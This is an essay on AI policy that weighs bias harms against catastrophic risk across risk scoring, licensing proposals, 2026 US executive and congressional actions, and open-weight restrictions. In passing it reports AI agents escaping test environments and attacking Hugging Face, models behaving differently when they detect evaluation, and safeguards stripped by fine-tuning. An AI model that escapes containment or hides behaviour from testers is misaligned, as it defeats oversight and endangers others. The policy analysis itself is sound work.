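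Many companies avoid percentages and instead score probability and severity from 1 to 5, then multiply the two scores. Bias might get 5 for probability and 2 for severity, for a result of 10. The attack might get 1 and 5, for a result of 5, so bias looks twice as important. But the scale treats the attack as only two and a half times as severe as the bias, when in dollars it is 2,000 times as severe. If someone raises the attack's probability score from 1 to 3, its result rises to 15, above bias. The Code allows both methods, as well as labels such as "moderate" or "critical", so a developer has considerable freedom to choose a scale that gives a convenient answer.

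Counting human extinction makes the problem worse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) repeats a common argument that an enormous loss has a high expected cost even if it is very unlikely. If the company put the loss from extinction at 1,000 times the $1 trillion above, bias would rank first only if the yearly chance of extinction were below 1 in 2 million. Present harms would then almost always rank lower, however well they were measured.

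Their own thesis is that AI's present effects may make other catastrophes more likely, which is a different objection to scoring each risk separately. For example, competition between states over AI could discourage safety precautions and make international cooperation harder. They offer this as a hypothesis and don't quantify it, but if they are right, a score that counts only a problem's direct victims is too low.

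Even with a correct ranking, the company would not know where to spend its money. Suppose $1 million of bias testing would cut the harm from bias by a fifth, or $100 million a year, while $1 million of weapons safeguards would cut the chance of an attack by a twentieth. If that chance is 0.1%, the expected harm from an attack is twice the harm from bias, but the safeguards would reduce it by only $50 million. The company should do the bias testing first, although bias has the lower score.

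Companies also tend to count only their own losses, which are much smaller than society's. A draft guide to technology risk announced in NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) would have organisations express risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can divide resources among "competing risk types". This helps them compare, say, a data breach with a power failure. But both kinds of harm can look small in a company's accounts, because an applicant who never learns why a tool rejected her costs the vendor nothing, and a trillion-dollar attack can cost the developer no more than it owns.

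### Separate thresholds and minimum duties

A company can avoid comparing the two kinds of harm if each has its own limit. The EU Code takes this approach to the risks a developer has identified. The developer defines tiers for each risk, mostly by what the model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer may go ahead with the model only if it finds every identified risk acceptable, so an excellent record on bias can't make up for a model that gives too much help with weapons.

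Capability tiers work better for weapons risks than for bias. A model may progress from explaining a textbook to helping an expert, and testers can check for each step. Bias does not follow such steps, since a more capable model may be more or less biased. The Code sensibly lets developers use other criteria for risks outside the compulsory four. For bias, one criterion could be that the model ranks matched CVs equally regardless of the applicant's sex.

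Under the Code, the developer still has to judge how much harm is tolerable when it sets limits. A company could set a strict limit for weapons and a loose one for bias. It also has to judge whether the overall risk is acceptable, which involves some of the same difficulty as adding unlike harms together. But it has to justify its criteria in writing to the EU's AI Office, and officials can question a stated limit more easily than a weight hidden inside a score.

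Minimum duties prevent a different failure, in which a company rates a risk as low and then does nothing about it. A law could require every covered developer to run certain tests for each category of risk, however likely the developer thinks the risk is. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) proposes such baseline safeguards for AI in "safety-critical or rights-critical settings", including tests against deliberate attack, published documentation and secure handling of data. Kasirzadeh argues that people may never agree on the chance of extinction but can agree on measurable standards.

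Kasirzadeh considers the objection that fixes for today's systems won't work on a superintelligent one. She replies that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps, and that aircraft inspections became strict through decades of learning from failures. This is a good argument for most AI harms but a weaker one for a catastrophe, because society can't learn much from a failure it doesn't recover from. Tests for weapons and loss of control therefore need to be in the minimum before any accident has shown that they are necessary.

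The EU could combine both methods by adding discrimination to the compulsory list and requiring only a light check, such as a matched-CV test before each release. Most of the extra work would fall on the AI Office, which would need people who could judge the results. The chairs of the European Commission's drafting process have already called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Without new staff, the office might have to take specialists off weapons cases.

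### When a shared list produces shared work

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe collaborations in which one group handles fairness and the other handles alignment, and nobody asks how the two interact. They call this compartmentalised coexistence. It can help build a broad coalition, but both groups may overlook the problems they share. In critical bridging, by contrast, the groups define a problem and design tests or standards together.

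A framework connects the two kinds of harm if removing one from its list would change how people work on the other. If NIST removed weapons, a hiring-tool vendor could carry on as before, and removing discrimination from the EU Code would change little for a developer's weapons team. By this test, both documents mostly contain separate programmes. The NIST framework can serve both aims at a company that chooses to act on all of it, but in the EU Code the two aims are nearly independent, because its firm duties concern catastrophic risk and manipulation.

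Some of the work overlaps, particularly where both harms have the same cause. NIST warns of "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on one model and therefore fail in the same way. A registry that links products to the models they run on would help both bias and security teams trace such failures. Both teams also need tests that a model can't recognise, because a model that behaves better when it detects a test could hide a bias towards men or an ability to hack. The Code tells developers to consider whether a model can recognise an evaluation.

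Sharing model access between researchers who study bias and those who test for weapons risks could also help. The Code requires developers to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models and, where available, the models' reasoning. However, that access is for studying the systemic risks the developer has identified. If a developer decides that discrimination isn't one of them, the Code doesn't entitle a bias researcher to access, even though the model, computers and security arrangements are already in place for testing weapons risks.

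## Licensing and government approval before release

A licensing law requires a company to get the government's permission before releasing a model, whereas a risk-management framework lets the company decide for itself whether the model is safe enough to release. Under a licensing law, releasing a model without permission is illegal even if nobody gets hurt.

### How a licence would work

American vaccine makers already need government approval before they can sell a vaccine. According to Guha and colleagues, a company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) information about the vaccine and its manufacturer, the results of laboratory and clinical studies, and a draft label. Officials review the file, sometimes inspect the manufacturer, and decide whether to approve the vaccine. An AI licence could follow the same steps. The two versions below are hypothetical.

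| Step | Frontier model | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The developer | The vendor |
| What officials examine | Tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control; security of the weights | Impact ratios, matched-CV tests, access for disabled applicants |
| Who decides | A new federal office | An employment or civil rights agency |
| When the company must reapply | After an update that makes the model much more capable | After retraining, or before using the tool for a new kind of job |
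| How approval ends | The office suspends the licence and the developer cuts off access | The agency suspends the licence and employers stop using the tool |

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license both sophisticated general-purpose models and AI used in high-risk situations, so it might have addressed both present harms and catastrophic risk. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham wanted to license dominant platform companies instead of particular models. Under their proposal, executives would have certified every year that their company was meeting its duties, including reducing risks such as discrimination and addictive behaviour.

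A law could also require a licence before training begins. Anderljung and colleagues, a group that included OpenAI researchers, suggested this because thieves might steal a dangerous model that its developer never meant to sell. The timing also matters for loss of control. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a licence required only for public release would not have prevented the attack.

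### Two reasons to require permission

People worried about catastrophe favour licensing mainly because some harms can't be undone. If a model helped cause a pandemic, a court could fine the developer afterwards, but that wouldn't reverse the deaths, and the developer probably couldn't pay for the damage. Licensing also requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough before release, whereas officials would otherwise have to show that it is dangerous before they could act.

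Requiring approval before release would delay some safe models, because tests make mistakes. Suppose 1 in 50 new models is dangerous, and the tests catch 80% of the dangerous models but also wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. Among 50 models, officials would on average stop 0.8 dangerous models and delay 4.9 safe ones, or about six safe models for each dangerous one. Those delays are well worth accepting if the dangerous model would have killed thousands of people, but less so if the harm is small or the company can easily fix it after release.

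The argument from present harms depends more on what buyers and victims can't see. Patients can't judge a drug by looking at it, and rejected applicants rarely learn enough about a hiring tool to sue. A regulator could test the tool before employers used it. "An FDA for Algorithms", a 2017 article by Andrew Tutt, proposed a broad version of this. The FDA already does something similar for medicine. According to Guha and colleagues, it had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, the first in 1995.

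### What regulators can test

Guha and colleagues doubt that regulators could write good standards for frontier models. A test before sale works best when it resembles how people will use the product, and nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when it comes out. A hiring tool is much easier to test because its purpose is known. The tests are therefore better for hiring tools, even though the reason for requiring approval is stronger for frontier models.

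Even a long-established test can miss a present harm. Car regulators have used crash-test dummies for decades, but the dummies were mostly modeled on male bodies, which could explain why women and men fare differently in real crashes. Similarly, a hiring tool might pass a test on typical CVs but work badly for applicants with long career breaks.

Updates also complicate licensing, because a developer may change a model every few weeks and a regulator has to decide which changes need new approval. The FDA has begun to let makers of AI devices describe some future updates in their first application. This covers limited changes, but not a move to a different setting or group of patients. The same rule would suit hiring tools. A vendor could correct a small error without asking, but would need new approval before selling a tool tested on bank clerks to a hospital hiring nurses.

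Government review also involves a tradeoff between speed and thoroughness. The FDA's median review time for drugs was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 it had fallen to 10.1 months for standard applications, but researchers found that the agency may have saved time by relying on less evidence. Even ten months would be very slow for frontier AI, given that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after GPT-5.6.

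Applications could overwhelm an agency that licensed ordinary software. If vendors sold 1,000 hiring and credit tools and each needed approval for four updates a year, officials would have to review 4,000 updates a year. By comparison, the FDA approved 221 AI medical devices in 2023. Licensing only frontier models would produce far fewer applications, though Guha and colleagues warn that the number could grow as capable models become cheaper to build.

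### Would it stop misuse?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that licensing would concentrate power without stopping misuse. Criminals don't apply for licences, and they can use a foreign model or wait until someone can train an equally capable one cheaply. The licensed companies face fewer competitors, and if everyone relies on a handful of models, one flaw can affect everyone. Guha and colleagues raise similar doubts about enforcement, noting that the designs of many advanced systems, and the software for training them, are already public.

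This is a good objection to licensing as a defence against criminals, but it has little bearing on accidents. The agents that escaped in 2026 belonged to well-known American companies, which would have to apply for a licence and would risk a great deal by operating without one. Anderljung and colleagues also partly answer the objection on misuse by suggesting that a licence to develop a model could require strong protection against theft. Licensing can also help without stopping every attacker, if it delays dangerous capabilities long enough for others to repair their software.

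To make evasion harder, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) proposes registration, which is lighter than licensing, in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. Developers would confidentially tell the government about a model's size, training data, safety tests and known risks, but would not have to meet any standard. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, much as employers do if they fail to check that someone may legally work in the country. A foreign developer would therefore have to register before selling to American businesses.

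Officials could also suspend a registration, which would work as an off switch if buyers' software checked the registration every time it used the model. This would do little to stop a criminal running his own copy, and suspending a popular model could suddenly disable thousands of harmless products built on it. Hadfield first made the proposal in 2023 with Tim O'Reilly and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later co-wrote the article by Guha and colleagues.

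### What $10 million costs a small company

Whether licensing protects large companies from competition depends largely on how much of its cost is fixed. If every applicant spent $10 million a year on tests, lawyers and paperwork, and companies otherwise kept a fifth of their revenue as profit, licensing would take all the profit of a company with $50 million in revenue but only 0.5% of the profit of a company with $10 billion.

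| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 50% |
| Profit before compliance | $2 billion | $4 million |
| Result after compliance | $1.99 billion profit | $6 million loss |

If sales stayed the same, the large company could recover the money by raising prices 0.1%. The small one would have to raise them 50% and would probably lose most of its customers.

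Making part of the cost depend on revenue only partly solves the problem. If the licence cost $2 million plus 0.08% of revenue, the large company would still pay $10 million. The small company would pay about $2 million, or 10% of its revenue, which is still a hundred times the large company's share.

Delay has a similar effect. A start-up that spends $2 million a month would spend $20 million during a ten-month review before earning anything from its first model. A large company could keep selling its previous model while it waited.

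Evidence from other industries suggests these barriers are real, but it doesn't show how large they would be for AI. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug to market, but much of that pays for research a company would have to do anyway, and patents also limit competition in medicine. Another study they cite found that new types of medical device faced serious competition only from established companies. Some research on licensed occupations also weakens the case for very strict rules, because it finds that each additional requirement improves service quality less than the one before.

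Large companies may therefore support licensing partly because it hurts their rivals. Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing regime in 2023. His motives don't determine whether the policy is good, but they are a reason to check who would write the standards and which companies could afford to meet them.

### Exempting small companies

Legislators usually deal with this problem by exempting small developers. A House discussion draft from June 2026 covered only developers with revenue above $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. SB 53 uses the same figure for its heavier duties. For a developer at that threshold, a $10 million compliance cost is 2% of revenue, which most companies could survive. The company with $20 million in revenue pays nothing.

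The exemption also covers most companies that sell hiring tools. If, to use invented figures, 100 vendors each earn $20 million a year and each one's tool wrongly rejects 10,000 applicants a year, then tools that need no licence wrongly reject a million applicants a year. Raising the threshold to protect competition would exempt even more vendors. Employers and banks that use such tools are deployers, so a licence for developers would not bind them, whatever their revenue.

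Thresholds can also miss dangerous models. Guha and colleagues point out that few people had heard of OpenAI before ChatGPT, so a law that licensed only companies with many users might have missed it. A compute threshold covers an obscure company with a very large model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the July version of the FRONTIER Act set its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, as SB 53 does. But compute thresholds become less useful as developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an article on LessWrong, explains that the bill would have let its new office review and change the thresholds. The office would also have had to license auditors, write rules and read incident reports.

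A better design for both agendas would set requirements by use as well as by size. A frontier developer would undergo the full review, while a hiring-tool vendor would take a standard bias test before its first sale. If the test cost $20,000, a vendor with $20 million in revenue would pay 0.1% of its revenue, the same share as the large company in the table. The EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems are similar, but for most uses the vendor does the assessment itself.

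### The June order and what followed

No American state requires approval before a frontier model is released. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that the three state frontier laws centre on transparency and reporting. The federal government has come closer to requiring approval, but it has no licensing law.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier proposal had allowed 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the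 New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. This stops officials from using that section as the legal basis for a licence, but it doesn't limit their powers under other laws. Fenwick, a law firm, describes the provision as barring the government from making the review compulsory, which is broader than the wording.

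Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked in a letter what legal authority and technical evidence the department had relied on (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

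On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and Altman said publicly that the government had asked for the restriction. The administration approved a wider launch in July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that these events turned a voluntary programme into a licensing system in practice. After what happened to Anthropic, other companies had good reason to treat a request as an order.

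That seems a fair description of the pressure on developers, but the system lacks most of the safeguards that make a licence tolerable. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it, so applicants can't know what standard they have to meet. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it worries that a president could use the same power to favour a friendly company or to demand changes to a model's answers about politics. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court.

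Licensing can therefore concentrate power in the government as well as in large companies. It also did nothing in this case to reduce present harms, because the classified test measures only hacking.

### Blocking a model or licensing it

In September 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating a bill that would write into law some of what the administration was doing informally. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block models it judged unsafe. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that federal courts would have a role. According to Stan, a company could go to those courts to challenge a decision to block its model. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*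 (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had published no text by mid-September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

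A power to block releases is weaker than a licensing requirement when officials are too busy to examine a model. Under the Senate draft, the developer could release the model anyway, whereas a developer that needs a licence has to wait. An understaffed office with only a power to block would let some dangerous models through, while one that issued licences would delay many safe ones.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward more detailed proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

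| Proposal | Who tests | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval before release |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, House) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |

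Of the three bills, only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would have evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release, so it might have caught the models that attacked Hugging Face. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

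For the rejected job applicant, the most important difference is that the Senate draft would override state AI laws, perhaps including Colorado's, while none of the three December proposals would displace stronger state laws. The December proposals would still leave the hiring tool itself unlicensed.

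## Restrictions on open-weight models

If officials suspend a model's licence, the developer can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but not to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Many people who worry about catastrophe therefore want limits on which weights companies may publish, while researchers who study bias often want companies to publish more. Restrictions on open weights can put the two agendas in direct conflict, although people within each camp disagree.

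### What publishing the weights changes

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identifies five differences between open and closed models. More people can use an open model, and they can adapt it more freely. They can also run it on their own computers, so a hospital doesn't have to send patients' records to an AI company. But the developer can't withdraw the model, and by default it can't see what people do with it.

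People who adapt a model can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train a model a little further, on examples of it complying, until it stops refusing. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that this sometimes takes only minutes. Closed models have further protections, such as filters that block dangerous answers and bans on abusive users. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these measures require control over access, so a developer permanently loses them by publishing the weights.

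Some open models refuse very little even before anyone modifies them. The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or potentially dangerous biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### Four kinds of restriction

Governments can restrict open weights in several ways:

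- A release threshold forbids a company to publish weights above a certain level of computing power or capability, or until the model has passed certain tests.
- Liability for modified copies makes the original developer pay for some of the harm that other people cause with altered versions.
- Export controls require a licence to send weights abroad. Publishing weights online sends them everywhere at once, so Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that such controls work only at the right chokepoints.
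- Under staged access, a developer gives a model first to a small group, such as security researchers, and widens access if no serious problem emerges. Publishing the weights is the last stage.

Liability for modified copies is the hardest of these to design. Few companies would publish weights if they had to pay for any harm done with altered copies, since they can neither monitor those copies nor recall them. But a developer that never had to pay would have little financial reason to make safeguards harder to remove. A court could instead consider how cheap and predictable the modification was. The shutdown requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047 raised a similar problem, because a developer can shut down only the copies it still controls.

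### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the right question is how much risk an open model adds to what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already make possible:

marginal risk = harm with the open release − harm without it

Their test has six steps. Sexual deepfakes make a useful example because they are already common:

1. Specify the threat. An abusive man wants to make a sexual image of his former partner from her holiday photos.
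2. Assess the risk without open models. He could use photo-editing software, but a convincing result takes skill.
3. Assess existing defences. A closed image service can refuse his request and ban him, and a website can take the picture down.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Do more people make such images once they can run an open model at home?
5. Ask how hard it is to defend against the added risk. Nobody can ban him from using software on his own computer.
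6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

The marginal risk seems substantial here, because an open model replaces the skill he lacks and he can remove any safeguards. The marginal risk for biological weapons is less clear. MacCarthy describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, told an open Chinese model with its safeguards removed that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked it how to make poliovirus. The model answered, which shows that the safeguards were gone. To assess the marginal risk, we would also need to know whether the answer was correct, whether the same information was available in a library, and whether an amateur could do the laboratory work.

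In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven kinds of misuse, including both of these, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly measured the marginal risk. They called for better evidence and did not conclude that open models were safe.

The estimated risk of an open model also depends on the baseline. A comparison with closed models assumes that criminals can get the same help from them, which is doubtful if the closed models refuse. The baseline can also rise with each release. Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year, and each new open model raises the number by 5%. Each increase looks small, but after ten releases there are about 163 attacks a year. A regulator that compared each model only with the previous one would miss most of the increase, so it should also compare the risk with its level on a fixed date.

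A test at release can't show that an open-weight model will stay safe. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. It recommends repeating evaluations when specified changes occur and applying the strictest checks to any open model that surpasses the best closed ones. Evaluators should also test a version with its safeguards removed, since an attacker would run that version.

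### The American government's 2024 advice

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, took a similar approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that President Biden had ordered. The report found too little evidence to justify restrictions, according to the advocacy group Public Knowledge. NTIA therefore advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict the weights of the models then available.

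NTIA's advice was conditional. It wanted officials to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it, and to keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later. Much of the evidence has since changed. AISI says two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has observed. If open models catch up, the answer to NTIA's question could change too.

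### How far behind open models are

AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. In one simulation, a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, the open model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. The simulated network had no staff defending it, so the result is weaker evidence about well-protected companies. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper than comparable closed models. On the tasks that it and Claude Opus 4.6 both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

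The research group Epoch AI tracks the gap between open and closed models in *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on.

| Source | What it measured | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall capability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
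| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

The most recent figures for the gap are four months overall, from May, and six to seven months in hacking, from October. The overall gap may be somewhat larger than four months, because open models do worse on the private tests. AISI and Epoch AI used different hacking tests, so their figures don't show that the hacking gap widened between July and October.

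### China's draft export controls

Most of the strongest open models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, are Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). A decision in Beijing could therefore affect the supply of open models more than a US law.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. A start-up in Kenya could keep using a Chinese model that is already public, but the model's developer might need permission to publish its successor.

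China would ban outright the export of core technologies for large models trained on sensitive national data, and for agents that serve defence or critical information infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

Public consultation closed on 15 November. In the meantime, exporters must register certain transfers. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, so the interim rule has not stopped open publication. But the government could later use the same procedure to refuse a release. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing wants both openness and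 control and hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

China's draft controls do little directly to address present harms or catastrophic risk. The commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse, including AI that writes malicious software by itself. The controls might therefore reduce catastrophic risk if officials refused the most dangerous releases, but they could also deprive bias researchers abroad of the best models they can inspect.

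### American policy

The United States has no general ban on open weights. Chinese open-weight developers face allegations of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put any companies on its trade blacklist over these allegations. Zhou describes a narrower response that combines limits on government purchasing, support for American open models, and technical defences against distillation.

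The White House's voluntary testing programme excludes open-weight models made by American companies, as Hess reported in August in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, adds in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that officials might review these models later if their abilities jumped. Reviewing them only after a jump suits open models poorly, because officials might not discover the jump until the developer had published the weights. It also leaves the government with less of the evidence NTIA advised it to collect.

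MacCarthy opposes banning open models as a class, but wants the review to cover them because they can misbehave in the same way as closed ones. Kimi K3, for example, reportedly escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems. His argument is convincing for accidents, because a developer can test for and fix such behaviour before release whether or not it plans to publish the weights.

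He is less convincing on enforcement. If a model failed its review, he would have the government order platforms such as Hugging Face to remove it and cloud companies to stop running it. This would keep most businesses away from the model but do less against a skilled group, which could share copies directly and run them on its own machines. A ban on hosting might work better against sexual deepfakes than against a planned attack, because many people who make deepfakes depend on a convenient website or app.

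### Unexpected allies

Companies, security analysts and accountability researchers defend open weights for different reasons. Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies signed an open letter in July 2026 warning about "premature restrictions" of open-weight models (Chow, 2026). An article in Just Security argues on national security grounds that shutting down American open-weight development would probably lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models. Hedlin shares this concern and concludes that the United States should make safer open models a national priority.

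Kapoor and colleagues include people from the Center for Democracy and Technology, Hugging Face and Mozilla AI, who wrote in a personal capacity. They argue that outside scrutiny matters because developers often employ few people from the groups most likely to suffer from bias. They also expect open models to reduce the risk of many products sharing one flaw, because companies customise the models in different ways.

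Opponents of open weights are also a mixed group. The International Center for Law & Economics criticises Dean Ball, who leads strategic futures at OpenAI, for calling open weights "inherently decelerationist". Ball objects that open weights discourage investment in better models. A safety advocate who wants slower development might consider that a benefit. Some positions fall between the two sides, including that of *Beyond the Binary* (2026), by the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that tested policies against five AI scenarios.

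| Organisation or group | Main interest | Stated position or finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Palantir and Meta | Business | "Premature restrictions" would harm competition and send users to Chinese AI | Chow |
| Little Tech Association | Start-ups | Campaigned alongside Nvidia for the value of open models | MacCarthy |
| International Center for Law & Economics | Markets and regulation | Keep a mix of open and closed models; drop export controls that fail | International Center for Law & Economics |
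| Academics and civil-society staff, writing personally | Accountability and open science | Open weights help outsiders investigate; evidence of marginal risk is insufficient | Kapoor and colleagues |
| UK AI Security Institute | Security | Open models have real benefits, but releasing dangerous ones creates an irreversible risk | AISI |
| Centre for Future Generations | Long-term technology policy | Governments should look beyond a choice between open and closed | *Beyond the Binary* |
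| SaferAI | Catastrophic risk | A leading open model refused no risky tasks in its test | The Next Web |

Campaigners against sexual deepfakes could ally with the safety community, since both have reason to object when a developer publishes a model whose safeguards anyone can remove. The connection was already visible during the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, when Kamala Harris, then US vice president, described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes and asked, "is that not existential for her?" *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) interprets this as a challenge to the summit's focus on human extinction. Her remark shows a shared concern about safety more than a shared policy, since she was not calling for limits on open weights.

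A law that serves both groups would also need careful drafting. An image model can produce convincing deepfakes with far less training compute than a frontier language model, so a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss it. A law aimed at image models wouldn't address hacking or biological threats. Legislators could cover both by requiring tests for each capability, whatever the model's size. But open image models such as Stable Diffusion have circulated for years, and a limit on new releases can't recall them. Deepfake victims would probably gain more from rules for the websites and apps that offer such models.

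### Could researcher access replace openness?

If bias researchers only need to study models, governments could let companies keep their weights private but require them to give outside researchers access. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examines whether other methods could achieve the aims of open release. How well such access works depends on what the researcher wants to do.

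A researcher can test whether a model ranks men above women by sending it matched CVs through an ordinary programming interface. To learn how the model produces the bias, she may have to look inside it, which requires the weights or a secure facility where she can work with them. To trace the bias to its source, she needs the training data. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of open models often don't publish this data. For tracing the source, good access to a closed model and its data would be better than open weights alone.

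Closed models pose two problems for researchers that a law could address. Companies regularly retire old models, so other scientists may be unable to repeat an experiment. Companies' filters can also block legitimate work, such as a study that needs a model to imitate abusive posts. A statute could require companies to preserve each model for a set period, such as five years, and to give approved researchers a version without filters. An independent body would have to approve the researchers, because a company could otherwise turn away its critics.

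Researcher access could settle much of the conflict over studying bias, but even excellent access would leave the disputes about competition and control. A start-up can't build a product in a research facility, and a hospital that wants to keep its records on its own computers needs the weights. Kapoor and colleagues also value open models because they let people outside a few companies decide what a model should and shouldn't do.

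### Would a delay of a few months help?

Another compromise would be to let companies publish weights only some months after a comparable closed model appears. The existing lag between closed and open models already has a somewhat similar effect. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that open models have advanced too far for limits on closed ones to achieve much. AISI is more cautious, and notes that its results don't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability.

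Preparation time helps most with old flaws that defenders can repair in advance, and less with new ones. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Once attackers have a model that can do this, they can repeat it with every new fix, however long the developer waited before releasing the model.

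A delay of a few months would also do little against a biological attack if the defence is a new vaccine or better screening of DNA orders, which could take years. People who worry mainly about pandemics would probably prefer a limit that lasted until those defences existed. For loss of control, a delay would at least give developers time to see how similar closed models behave.

Bias researchers might accept a delay in the release of a model's weights if they could study the model in the meantime. Suppose a biased model causes 1,000 wrongful rejections a month, and researchers need two months with the weights to find the bias. Making them wait six months to start would lead to 6,000 more wrongful rejections than giving them secure access from the first day. A staged release that guaranteed such access could therefore address both present harms and catastrophic risk, whereas a delay without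 it would bring the two aims into conflict.

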